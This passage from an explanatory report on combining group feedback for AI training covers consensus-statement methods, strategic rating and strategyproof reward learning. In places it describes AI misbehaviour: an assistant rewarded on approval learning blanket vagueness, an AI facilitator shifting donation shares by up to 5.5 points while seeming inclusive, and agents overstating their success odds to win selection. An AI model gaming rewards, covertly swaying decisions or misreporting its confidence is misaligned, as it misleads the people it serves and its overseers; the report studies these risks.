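Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, varied the number of candidate statements in a Habermas-style method from 1 to 50. They scored the results by egalitarian perplexity, a fairness measure based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, where lower is better. The method scored 15.54 with one candidate, when there is nothing to elect, and 15.55 with fifty, so the election added no measurable benefit. A simpler method that generated the same number of candidates and kept the best one scored better at every number of candidates. But the statements came from Gemma 2 9B, a small general-purpose model, not from models trained on human groups' ratings, so the result doesn't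 contradict the human experiments.

#### A rule that gives minorities a veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method itself because it follows even a slight majority, which they consider a strange way to look for common ground. Plan D shows the problem. Participants 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to D by a single point, so A beats D by 3 to 2 and wins the Schulze election, even though everyone would give D at least a 6 and two people give A a 2.

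Chooi and colleagues propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. The larger a group of voters, the more texts it can veto. A group that makes up a share t of the voters blocks a text when all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the alternatives to that text. The core consists of the texts that no group blocks.

Applied to the four plans, the rule works as follows:

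- Participants 4 and 5 are 40% of the voters, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the plans to A. They prefer B, C and D, which is 75%, so they block A.
- Participants 1, 2 and 3 are 60% of the voters, so they need to prefer more than 40% of the plans to D. They prefer only A, which is 25%, so D survives.
- Everyone prefers D to B and to C, so the whole group blocks both.

D is the only plan left, but this result depends on the pool of candidates. If the writing model produced three more copies of A, four of the seven plans (57%) would be A. Participants 1, 2 and 3 could then block D, and participants 4 and 5 could no longer block A.

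The Schulze method avoids this problem when the copies are exact, which is why the DeepMind team chose it. Chooi and colleagues describe a case where that protection does harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze, because the 99 statements count as one. Under their veto rule, even a small minority can block it. The veto rule therefore needs a pool of statements that the voters broadly accept, and whoever controls the model that writes them has a large influence on that.

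They compared the rules using language models playing 100 voters with different backgrounds. They measured the share of voters that has to be ignored before nobody can block the chosen text. On abortion, this share averaged 1.08% for Schulze, 0.75% for the Borda count and 0.08% for a veto rule, compared with 6.09% for a text picked at random. Schulze's failures were small among 100 simulated voters, but in a group of five, where each person is 20% of the vote, the difference between rules could easily decide which plan is chosen.

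#### Agents that vote for absent people

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let AI agents take part while their users are away. Each user of the project's public website has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes. The agent then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The website uses the Schulze method to choose a winner from the agents' rankings.

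When someone adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent has reconsidered. Like scoring a missing reaction halfway between thumbs up and thumbs down, this risks treating an absent person as neutral.

Low and colleagues compared this process with nine others on ten discussions. Two AI judges estimated whether each participant would prefer the resulting statement to one a single model wrote from all the opinions. They also scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how specific and practical it was. The table gives the two judges' results for four of the methods.

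| Method | Preferred to the single model's statement | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| The same rankings, Bradley–Terry picks | 57% and 88% | 2.3 and 1.6 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank, Bradley–Terry picks | 24% and 36% | 2.3 and 1.8 |

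Changing the aggregation rule made little difference, as in Bakker and colleagues' experiment, but who wrote the candidates mattered much more. The last method is the closest of the four to the Habermas Machine, and both judges ranked it below the single model's statement. However, its writer was told to write sharply different policies, whereas DeepMind trained its writer on statements that people had rated highly. The judges also disagreed widely, and no human rated any of the results.

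The two measures conflicted. A statement that names a person and a deadline is harder to accept than a vaguer one because it gives someone a reason to object. A software release plan that everyone accepts because it leaves out the date would be useless.

### Objections to predicting consensus

A statement can win everybody's agreement and still be wrong. If the five colleagues all believe that Friday is 11 June, a personalised reward model should predict high agreement with a plan that repeats the mistake. Tessler and colleagues say that their machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They argue that ordinary democratic procedures have the same weakness, and that the machine belongs inside a larger process with expert evidence. Their follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026),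 suggests that an assistant could look up information for participants before they vote. In a work chat, the assistant could do this before it writes any candidates.

#### When predicted votes are wrong

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers how much people support each statement instead of asking them. Errors in these predictions are most likely to change the result when the group is closely divided, which is also when it most needs a vote. Suppose a model predicts each colleague's choice between two plans correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all five prefer the same plan, the predicted majority is right 94% of the time. For the 3–2 vote between A and B, it is right only 65% of the time.

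De and colleagues used real data to test how accurate predicted ratings are after aggregation. They predicted how a simulated jury would rate notes on X, then used the site's own formula to combine the predicted ratings. On 70% of posts, the top-scoring note was also the one ranked first using real ratings, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

They also found that the method of turning an uncertain prediction into a vote matters. If each of five people has a 60% chance of approving a text, recording the most likely answer for each gives five approvals, although the expected number is three. This inflated the scores on real ratings, so the team drew each vote at random according to its predicted probability. The Habermas Machine used each participant's most likely ranking. The 2026 follow-up suggests that a system could take its uncertainty about each person into account.

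The Habermas Machine's main safeguard is that real people vote on the shortlist after the simulated election. They can reject a poor statement, but they can't choose a good one that the simulated election has already eliminated. If the model wrongly predicts that participant 4 would hate plan D, the group may never see that plan.

In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. But on Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Agents that wrote from stored notes also produced opinions that were more alike than those of agents that had just interviewed their user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words. Asking participant 4 directly would be safer than expecting them to find and fix the model's mistake.

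#### People whom the model understands less well

A personalised reward model may predict some people's votes better than others'. Tessler and colleagues raise this risk for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and for those who find it hard to put their views into words. They cite research on dialect bias in language models but don't report how much prediction accuracy differs between groups in the Habermas Machine. If participant 4 writes in a second language and the model often predicts their votes wrongly, their views count for less, even though the aggregation rule treats everyone equally.

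Good writers may have more influence over the statement, and Bakker and colleagues warn that confident or authoritative people could too. The proposed remedies are more varied training data and clarifying questions when the model is unsure. A developer could also ask participants to rank a few statements themselves, then check whether the model predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others'.

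The writing model can also produce a statement that suits a group poorly. Chooi and colleagues gave a GPT model 20 statements on abortion and asked it for common ground. The result did well with a mixed set of simulated voters, of whom only 0.55% had to be ignored. With conservative voters, 23.1% had to be ignored, compared with 17.5% for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced the 23.1% to 10.7%.

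#### Dissent behind a shared statement

A statement that begins "We believe" can make a divided group look united. In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, two participants thought speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted them lower, to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate and that people needed more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel use and pollution. This statement draws on the third person's reasons but omits their view that limits should be lower. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous or use it to justify an unwarranted decision.

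Some critics think the aim is mistaken. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine and, by the same paper's summary, argues that the choices of target, training data and aggregation method each imply a view of what discussion is for. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the team's statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

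The DeepMind team replies that common ground need not mean full agreement. In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can set out what the group agrees on and where it still differs, as a starting point for a vote or negotiation. That format would suit the five colleagues. The assistant could write that everyone accepts a limited release on Friday, but that three people would prefer a full release and two strongly object to a full release. A system that picks the statement with the most predicted agreement won't necessarily produce this format, so the developer would have to ask for it.

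In Tessler and colleagues' main experiments, participants said the final group statement best expressed their current view in 66.6% of rounds, but in 33.3% they chose the opinion they had written at the start.

### What carries over to feedback in a chat

A trainer should keep each person's ratings together with that person's own words. If participant 4's rating of 2 for plan A stays linked to their message about weekend work, a reward model can learn that people with this concern dislike full Friday releases. The trainer can then predict reactions to new plans and change the aggregation rule without collecting new ratings, neither of which is possible if the provider stores only the total thumbs up and thumbs down.

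Chat feedback is less informative than the data in these experiments. DeepMind's participants wrote their opinions in private, then rated or ranked several statements on the same question. In a chat, the fifth participant may write only after reading four other messages, and a thumbs-down applies to a single reply, with no alternative for comparison. Some people never state an opinion. A product could come closer to the original design by asking each participant to write a sentence privately and then rank two or three drafts. This would be reasonable for a release decision but tiresome if repeated for every reply.

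Live discussion may also weaken the effect on agreement. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss for five minutes how to divide money among three charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash joined some discussions to summarise them or deal with problems such as drifting off topic. Agreement did not rise significantly compared with groups without AI, yet people preferred the discussions with it. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal.

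Across the two studies, the AI also shifted the share of money going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even where overall agreement stayed the same. These assistants had no personalised reward models and held no simulated elections, so this isn't a failed replication of the Habermas Machine. But the results suggest that a trainer who rewarded an assistant for a group's approval ratings could be rewarding it for making people feel included while it influenced their decision.

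DeepMind's two systems use a group's predicted or actual verdict to choose a text for that group. Neither trains a general assistant on each group's aggregated agreement score. They do fine-tune the writing model on statements that people rated as high quality, but that model only writes group statements. Their results therefore support using personalised predictions to pick an assistant's next reply, but they don't show that the chosen reply is a good training signal for an assistant that other people use.

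A developer could try to extend the method by rewarding the assistant for writing texts that suit the opinions it has just read. This would be better than rewarding plan A itself, because a cautious team's opinions would call for a different plan. But reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly for the reward model's scores than choosing among 16 candidates does. If the reward model slightly overestimates how much people like vague statements, choosing among 16 limits the damage, but an assistant trained on the scores could learn to be vague in every group.

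## Strategic rating and rules that resist it

The methods so far assume that people rate sincerely. Strategic rating means reporting something other than one's real opinion to move the result towards what one wants. It may work for a participant who can guess how a rule will use their rating.

Suppose participant 4 would honestly rate plan A 2 and plan B 5, but gives A a 1 and B a 7. Someone who sees only the submitted ratings could explain them in several ways.

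| Explanation | What participant 4 is doing | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feeling | Reporting a real hatred of A and love of B | Count the ratings as they stand |
| Strategy | Exaggerating a real preference so that B wins | Use a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration |
| Error | Misreading a plan or the scale | Ask participant 4 to check |
| Sabotage | Trying to damage the assistant or the project | Leave the ratings out |

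Strategic rating depends on the rule the group uses to decide. Someone who loves B would give it a 7 under any rule, but Participant 4 would have no reason to exaggerate if the group chose between A and B by majority vote, because a mild preference would count as much as a strong one.

Someone can sabotage the process without preferring any of the plans. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets, to post racist remarks. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that the pranksters used extreme messages and an extreme number of them. Limiting each person's total weight helps against large numbers of messages but not against extreme ones.

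Some ratings fit none of the four explanations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference. A rule that rewards honesty can't improve such answers, because the annotator has no opinion to report.

### Manipulating the release vote

When everyone rates honestly, A beats B under the mean by only two total points, 25 to 23. Participant 4 can make B win by rating A one point lower and B two points higher, which lowers A's mean to 4.8 and raises B's to 5.0. Participant 4 benefits from this because their honest rating of B is three points above their rating of A. Participant 5 already rates B 6, so they have less room to exaggerate and could only force a tie by acting alone.

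The majority can respond the same way. If participant 1 drops B from 4 to 1, A wins again, by 4.8 to 4.4. If all five people give a 7 to their preferred option of A and B and a 1 to the other, A wins by 4.6 to 3.4. The mean then picks the same winner as a majority vote, and the ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

Under the Borda count, the majority has the incentive to lie. Honest rankings give B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. Participants 1 and 2 can make A win by moving B from second place to last, which voting theorists call burying a rival. A then keeps its 6 points, B falls to 5 and C rises to 4.

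| Rule | Honest winner | Successful misreport | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | Participant 4 rates A 1 and B 7 | B wins, 5.0 to 4.8 |
| Minimum | B | Participant 1 rates B 1 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| Product | B | Participant 1 rates B 1 | A wins, 1,372 to 480 |
| Borda | B | Participants 1 and 2 rank B last | A wins, 6 to 5 |
| Middle grade | A | None | A wins |
| Majority comparison or Schulze | A | None | A wins |

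The results in the last two rows hold even if participants 4 and 5 work together. Three people give A a 7, so the other two can't lower its middle grade. They also already rank A last, so they can't take any more votes from it in the head-to-head contests. Participants 1, 2 and 3 have no reason to change their ratings because their favourite already wins.

Burying can backfire badly. Suppose all three members of the majority rank B last, and participants 4 and 5 respond by ranking C first. C now gets 7 points, A 6 and B 2, so the team postpones the release by a month, which is nobody's real first choice and has the lowest average rating. Participants 4 and 5 still gain from their response, because they prefer C to A.

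Lying doesn't always make the group worse off. When participants 1 and 2 bury B, the winner changes to the plan with the higher honest average. According to *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022), Lehtinen found in simulations that strategic voting lets people express how much they care, since someone with only a slight preference is less likely to manipulate. But even a lie that helps the group can harm a trainer, because the false rankings record that two people prefer a month's delay to a limited release. A reward model trained on them would learn a preference that nobody on the team has.

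### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A trainer might hope to find a better rule that removes these incentives. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem concerns rules with these features:

- A finite number of voters each submit a ranking of the options, and every ranking is allowed.
- The rule always names exactly one winner.
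- At least three options can win.

If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, it is a dictatorship. One fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, whatever the others submit.

The theorem guarantees only that some set of preferences gives somebody a reason to lie. In other cases nobody can gain from lying, as the majority row in the table shows. The problem disappears with two options, because voting for the option one dislikes can never help it lose. The assistant could offer only plans A and B, but whoever picked those two plans would have much of the power.

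Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem, but people can still rate strategically. Gibbard proved that under any decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some participant's best submission will sometimes depend on what the others submit. This holds whether people submit rankings, numbers or essays.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for whether a rule is strategyproof. With everyone else's reports held fixed, a participant can bring about a certain set of results by changing their own report. The rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gives each participant their favourite result from that set.

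The mean fails the test for participant 4. The other four people give A 23 points, B 18 and C 7, so participant 4 can make A or B win, but not C. They prefer B to A, but A wins if they rate honestly. Under majority comparison, A wins whatever ratings participant 4 gives, so they have nothing to gain by rating dishonestly.

#### What changes if the rule can use chance

Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1978. As Fickinger and colleagues state it, any strategyproof rule that may use chance must be a probability mixture of duples and unilateral rules. A duple limits the result to two fixed options, and a unilateral rule lets one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

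For example, the assistant could pick one participant at random and adopt that person's favourite plan. This rule, called random dictatorship, gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a participant's ballot matters only if the assistant picks that person, and then it decides the result. The assistant could also draw two plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. A wins if it is in the pair, and B wins otherwise, so A has a two-thirds chance.

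Both lotteries treat the five people equally and reward honesty. But whether the team releases its software to everyone on Friday then depends on luck, and Gibbard himself thought that drawing a ballot left too much to chance. Another weakness of a random dictatorship in a small group is that it can never choose a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

### Why the median works on a line

The impossibility depends on allowing every possible ranking. If everyone's preferences fit along a line, each participant can name their favourite position and the group can adopt the middle one. This rule is strategyproof without a dictator or a lottery.

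Suppose the team is choosing how many weeks to postpone the release, and the five participants' favourites are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1 and the mean is 1.4. If the group used the mean, participant 5, who wants four weeks, could ask for 17 and get four. Under the median, asking for 17 would leave the result at 1, because participant 5's favourite is already above the median.

Participant 5 could move the median only by naming a number below 1, which would shorten the delay. Likewise, any participant above or below the median can only move it away from their own favourite, and the person at the median already has what they want. This requires, as in Black's result on majority cycles, that participants like options less the further they lie from their favourite, but it doesn't matter how quickly their satisfaction falls.

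The release plans also lie on a line, and the median favourite is A. If participants 4 and 5 both claimed to prefer C, the median would still be A.

The middle-grade rule, which picks the plan with the highest median rating, isn't strategyproof, even though taking the median of positions on a line is. Suppose three people rate plan X at 2, 4 and 6 and plan Y at 3, 5 and 3. X wins with a median of 4 against 3. The second person prefers Y and can make it win by lowering their rating of X to 1, which reduces X's median to 2.

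#### Several issues at once

Most replies differ in more than one way, and taking the median on each issue separately can fail. Suppose the team decides two things: whether to release on Friday or in a month, and whether to include all customers or only a few. Participant 4 has these preferences, from best to worst:

1. all customers in a month
2. a few customers on Friday
3. a few customers in a month
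4. all customers on Friday

Three of the other four people want Friday, so the day is settled. The same four split 2–2 on the number of customers, so participant 4's vote decides it. If participant 4 honestly names their favourite plan, they vote for all customers and get their worst result. If they claim to want only a few customers, they get their second choice.

Participant 4 gains by lying because their opinion about the number of customers depends on the date. Issue-by-issue voting is safe from such lies only when people's preferences on each issue don't depend on the outcomes of the others and every combination of outcomes is possible. Both conditions often fail for written replies, since people usually want a short answer to a simple question and a longer one to a risky question.

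### Strategyproof reward training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for people who label pairs of replies. They assume each labeller wants the trained model to serve their own preferences and may misreport those preferences.

They show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences can be manipulated. One maximises total welfare and the other protects the worst-off labeller. With the welfare method, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the proof, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. For example, participant 4 could claim to care about section headings if only the plan they like has them.

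Complete protection against strategic rating can also reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method may reach only 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or a fifth for five people. The proof applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which only dictatorships and rules limited to two options are strategyproof.

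The following case shows how a fifth can arise. Five participants each have a different favourite reply, which they value at 1 and the others value at 0. All five value a sixth reply at 0.99. A dictator chooses their own favourite, which gives an average value of 0.2, when the sixth reply would have given 0.99. Picking the dictator at random does no better. A rule limited to two options can do even worse if both are useless.

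This is a worst case, and the release plans are much less extreme. If participant 4 were the dictator, B would win. With the bottom of the rating scale counted as zero, B gives the group 90% of A's average value. The group loses a lot mainly when people have different favourites but share a good second choice, which is when a group most needs a compromise.

#### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add assumptions that allow a better result. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, describes each reply by a list of known features, such as speed and detail. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. The method has four steps:

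1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons. The result is one weight per feature, which shows how much that labeller appears to want it.
2. Work out a range of weights that would also be consistent with the labeller's answers, since a limited number of comparisons can't determine the weights exactly.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across the labellers. Repeat this for all the weights in the ranges from step 2, which gives a set of possible medians.
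4. Score each possible version of the assistant by the worst result it could have under any of these medians, and choose the version with the best score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one. It prevents the method from choosing a version that looks good only because the estimates are uncertain.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of the features and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average features that the assistant can achieve must also form a box, meaning that it can set each feature's average anywhere in its range without affecting the others.

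In a box with an odd number of people and exact estimates, the method is a majority vote on each feature. If three of the five people want more speed, the median weight on speed is positive, and the assistant makes its replies as fast as possible. Participant 1 gains nothing by reporting a weight of 100 instead of 1.

Without the box, exaggeration can work again. Suppose three people must choose between a quick plan and a well-tested plan, and the assistant can't offer one that is both.

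| | Weight on speed | Weight on testing | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 3 | Well-tested |
| Second person | 5 | 2 | Quick |
| Third person | 1.5 | 1 | Quick |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | Well-tested |

The well-tested plan wins under the median weights, although two of the three people prefer the quick one. If the third person reports a weight of 5 on speed, the median for speed rises to 5 and the quick plan wins. Release decisions usually involve this kind of trade-off, so the box assumption is hard to defend for the five colleagues.

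#### What the algorithm guarantees

The method is approximately strategyproof. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most that labeller i can gain by misreporting is

κᵢ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and κᵢ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the assistant's possible behaviour. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit if the coverage stays the same. The comparisons must cover everything the assistant might do, because a dishonest labeller could try to push the assistant in any direction.

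For honest labellers, the gap between the method's average welfare and the best possible is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k × κ* × √(d/n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best version of the assistant. The first term comes from using the median in place of the mean, and it shrinks only as the number of labellers k grows. The second comes from uncertainty about each person's weights. The same limit applies if everyone follows a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

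These formulas suit large annotation projects better than group chats. Going from five labellers to a hundred makes the first term about 4.5 times smaller, but the second term contains k, so keeping it constant would take 400 times as many comparisons per person. A team of five can't shrink the first term by judging more replies.

The welfare guarantee also relies on the median of many labellers' weights coming close to the mean. The two can differ widely when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If 60% of labellers have a weight of 1 on speed and 40% have a weight of −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, and adding more labellers in the same proportions won't close the gap. Using the median keeps a minority from swaying the result by pretending to care strongly, but it also discounts strong preferences that are sincere.

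Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a related rule by treating a model's future work as a long list of choices between two replies. For each choice, people report which reply they prefer, but not how strongly. If each person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from the separate choices, nobody can gain by lying. They also prove that one model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, so the developer needn't pick a person at random and build a model just for them. Both results assume that the developer already has each person's reported preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues address the harder practical step of estimating those preferences from noisy comparisons.

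### Making dishonesty costly

Another approach is to keep a rule like the mean and charge people for misusing it. In a standard method from economics, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose each rating point is worth €10, and the group chooses the plan with the highest total. With honest ratings, A wins by 25 to 23. Without participant 1, B would have won by 19 to 18. Participant 1's report therefore lowers the others' total by one point, so participant 1 pays €10. Participants 2 and 3 pay the same. Participants 4 and 5 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

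If participant 4 now reports 1 for A and 7 for B, B wins. The other four people together value A at 23 and B at 18, so participant 4 must pay €50 for their five-point loss. Participant 4's own gain from B is worth €30, so the lie leaves them €20 worse off. Because each person must pay for the losses their report causes others, honest reporting is always at least as good as lying.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents that compete for selection. It also proves that a more obvious method fails, namely penalizing agents afterward for inaccurate predictions of their own success. Overstating the chance of success by d brings a penalty of η × d², where η sets the scale of the penalty. If the overstatement wins the agent a place worth b, the agent gains by lying whenever b is greater than η × d². With η at 100 and b at 1, it gains from any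 overstatement smaller than 0.1 that is enough to win the place. The penalties therefore discourage large lies but do not deter small ones in close contests. They also work only for claims that somebody can check later, such as whether a Friday release will fail, and not for wishes.

Payments for influence have serious problems in a group of colleagues. Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much people benefit when their wealth differs. A €50 charge might stop a junior employee from exaggerating but not a director. Participants can also collude. If reports had no upper limit, participants 4 and 5 could each claim that B was worth €1,000 more to them. B would then win even if either report were removed, so neither participant would pay anything.

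Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and designed their median method to avoid them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that work on annotator incentives has typically assumed that the annotators are contracted professionals. An employer can link a professional's pay to their ratings, but someone who clicks thumbs-down in a work chat has no contract for rating. Charging people to click would probably just stop them from giving feedback.

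#### Learning from what people do

Fickinger and colleagues look for a natural deterrent to lying instead of a fee. In a multi-principal assistance game, one AI system helps several people whose preferences it must learn. The people act first, and the system observes them before acting to maximise their total benefit. Someone who wants more influence can behave as if they liked something more than they do. The team shows that a computer can quickly work out the best way to do this, at least for one common learning method, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

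Their solution relies on people bearing the consequences of their actions. Suppose participant 4 has to release part of the software personally before the assistant plans the rest. To pretend to want a long delay, participant 4 would have to delay their own work. If this immediate loss is large enough, honest behaviour is best under any rule the system might use. The authors call such a situation collegial.

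Let β be how much people care about the direct results of their own actions compared with what the system does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, the proof requires β to be greater than M. This condition is strict, since with rewards up to 7, people would have to care more than seven times as much about the direct results of their own actions as about what the system does afterwards. A smaller β can still help. In a vote with three people, three options and random tie-breaking, the share of preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when β is 1.

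Ordinary chat feedback lies at the other extreme, because a thumbs-up has almost no direct consequence for the person who clicks. Developers could give more weight to actions that people take for their own benefit, such as using a draft or rewriting part of it. Participant 1 would be unlikely to send customers a bad announcement just to influence the assistant. But such actions are still ambiguous, since someone in a hurry may send a mediocre draft.

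### Whether the Schulze method resists manipulation

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which needs only rankings, so nobody can gain influence by changing a 5 to a 7 if the order stays the same. This is an advantage over averaging the ratings, but the Schulze method isn't strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it because it has no dictator and three or more options can win.

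The earlier seven-person cycle gives an example. Three people rank the plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Under Schulze, A wins, which is the last choice of the two people who rank B first. If both of them pretend to prefer C to B, C beats both A and B by 4 to 3, and they get their second choice instead. If only one of them lies, A and C tie, so even one person can gain a 50% chance of a better result.

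How easily people can find such opportunities matters as much as whether they exist. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections under eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. Each network acted as one voter and received that voter's preferences and limited information about the others', such as which option would win each head-to-head vote.

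Borda was easy to manipulate, even for small networks with little information. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax, the older rule that picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest victories in each cycle. When the simulation placed voters and options in a two-dimensional space of opinions, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either method. With the other two models of voters' preferences, they could gain by manipulating all eight methods.

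Holliday and colleagues didn't test the Schulze method. It always picks from among the Split Cycle winners, so it could plausibly be similarly resistant to manipulation, but this isn't guaranteed. Stable Voting also picks from among those winners, and it was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when head-to-head votes can tie. A group of five avoids such ties if everyone submits a full ranking, but ties are possible if one person stays silent.

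*Strategic Voting and Nomination* found in separate simulations that Borda and range voting, which adds up ratings, were among the methods most vulnerable to strategy. The available evidence therefore suggests that Schulze is harder to manipulate than the mean or Borda.

#### Manipulating a simulated election

In a simulated election, each person's ballot is predicted from what they have written, so a participant who wants to sway the result would misstate their views in their opinion or critique. For example, Participant 4 could write that a Friday release would be a disaster when they think it would only be inconvenient.

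The exaggeration might not affect the predicted ballot, since participant 4 already ranks A last. It could still affect the candidate plans, because the language model that writes them uses the same opinions as input. If the model treats "disaster" as a serious concern, it may produce more cautious plans for everyone to vote on. The Schulze method can't correct for this, because it only chooses among the plans it receives.

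Participants can also use critiques strategically. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minority views had more weight in the revised statements than in the first ones. A participant who noticed this could invent objections to an acceptable statement, hoping for a revision they prefer. The final vote limits the damage because the others can reject a revision that goes too far, but participants can also rank the shortlist strategically.

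The effect of a sentence on a language model is harder to predict than the effect of a rating of 7 on an average, so precise manipulation is difficult for a first-time user. But someone who uses the system every week can experiment and may learn which kinds of opinion influence the output.

### How often people vote strategically

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people stay honest even when lying would earn them money. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) put 144 people, mostly students, into committees of three that chose among four options by the Borda count. Each option paid each member a different amount. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences and, if the others voted honestly, could get their favourite option by ranking its main rival last. Success was worth €1.50.

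The researchers ran the experiment with two sets of payments. In half of the sessions, the informed member also saw the others' votes before choosing.

| What the informed member knew | Share who manipulated the outcome when they could |
|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11% and 17% |
| The others' preferences and actual votes | 50% and 52% |

Information about actual votes mattered because burying a rival is risky. If another member votes unexpectedly, the false ranking can make a much worse option win. Among informed members who hadn't seen the votes, 47% took a safer approach and moved their second choice up to first place to make sure it won. Their rankings were also false, but a trainer who looked only for members trying to make their first choice win would miss them.

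About a quarter of the members who knew nothing about the others also submitted false rankings. Kube and Puppe ran a further experiment in which nobody had extra information, and almost the same proportion submitted false rankings. Some participants apparently wanted to do something more interesting than report their preferences, so a false ranking alone is weak evidence that someone was acting strategically.

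How often people vote strategically also depends on the voting rule. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared three rules in groups of five voters with four options. Sincere votes were most common under plurality, where each person names one option, and least common under Borda. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* found that people vote strategically when the calculation is fairly easy, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely. Outside the laboratory, a study of American primary elections, cited in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018), found obvious strategic behaviour in only about 13% of voters.

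A strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy, because they may not recognise or trust this. A rule that participants can check for themselves, such as the median of five numbers, may therefore produce more honest feedback than a complicated rule with stronger proven guarantees.

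These experiments used elections with fixed payments, not ratings of an assistant's replies, and the committees never discussed the options. They suggest that people may rate strategically, but they don't measure how often this happens in group chats. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

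### When strategic rating is likely in a group chat

A small group gives each person more power than an election does. Participant 4 alone can change the mean for five colleagues, but would have almost no effect on it among thousands of users. Colleagues also learn each other's preferences from the discussion, which gives them much of the information that Kube and Puppe's informed members had.

Participants usually don't know the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't explain how they would combine opposite ratings from one group. Someone who doesn't know whether a product uses Borda has little reason to bury a rival, but exaggeration requires no calculation and works under any rule that adds up ratings. A developer could keep the rule secret to discourage clever strategies, but participants couldn't then check whether it treated them fairly. It seems better to publish a rule under which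 simple exaggeration doesn't work.

Public reactions make it easier for whoever reacts last to rate strategically. If participant 4 can see that A leads B by a small margin, they know how far to exaggerate. Hiding reactions until everyone has responded removes this advantage and reduces herding. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, people who saw the votes manipulated at a higher rate, which is a good reason to hide reactions.

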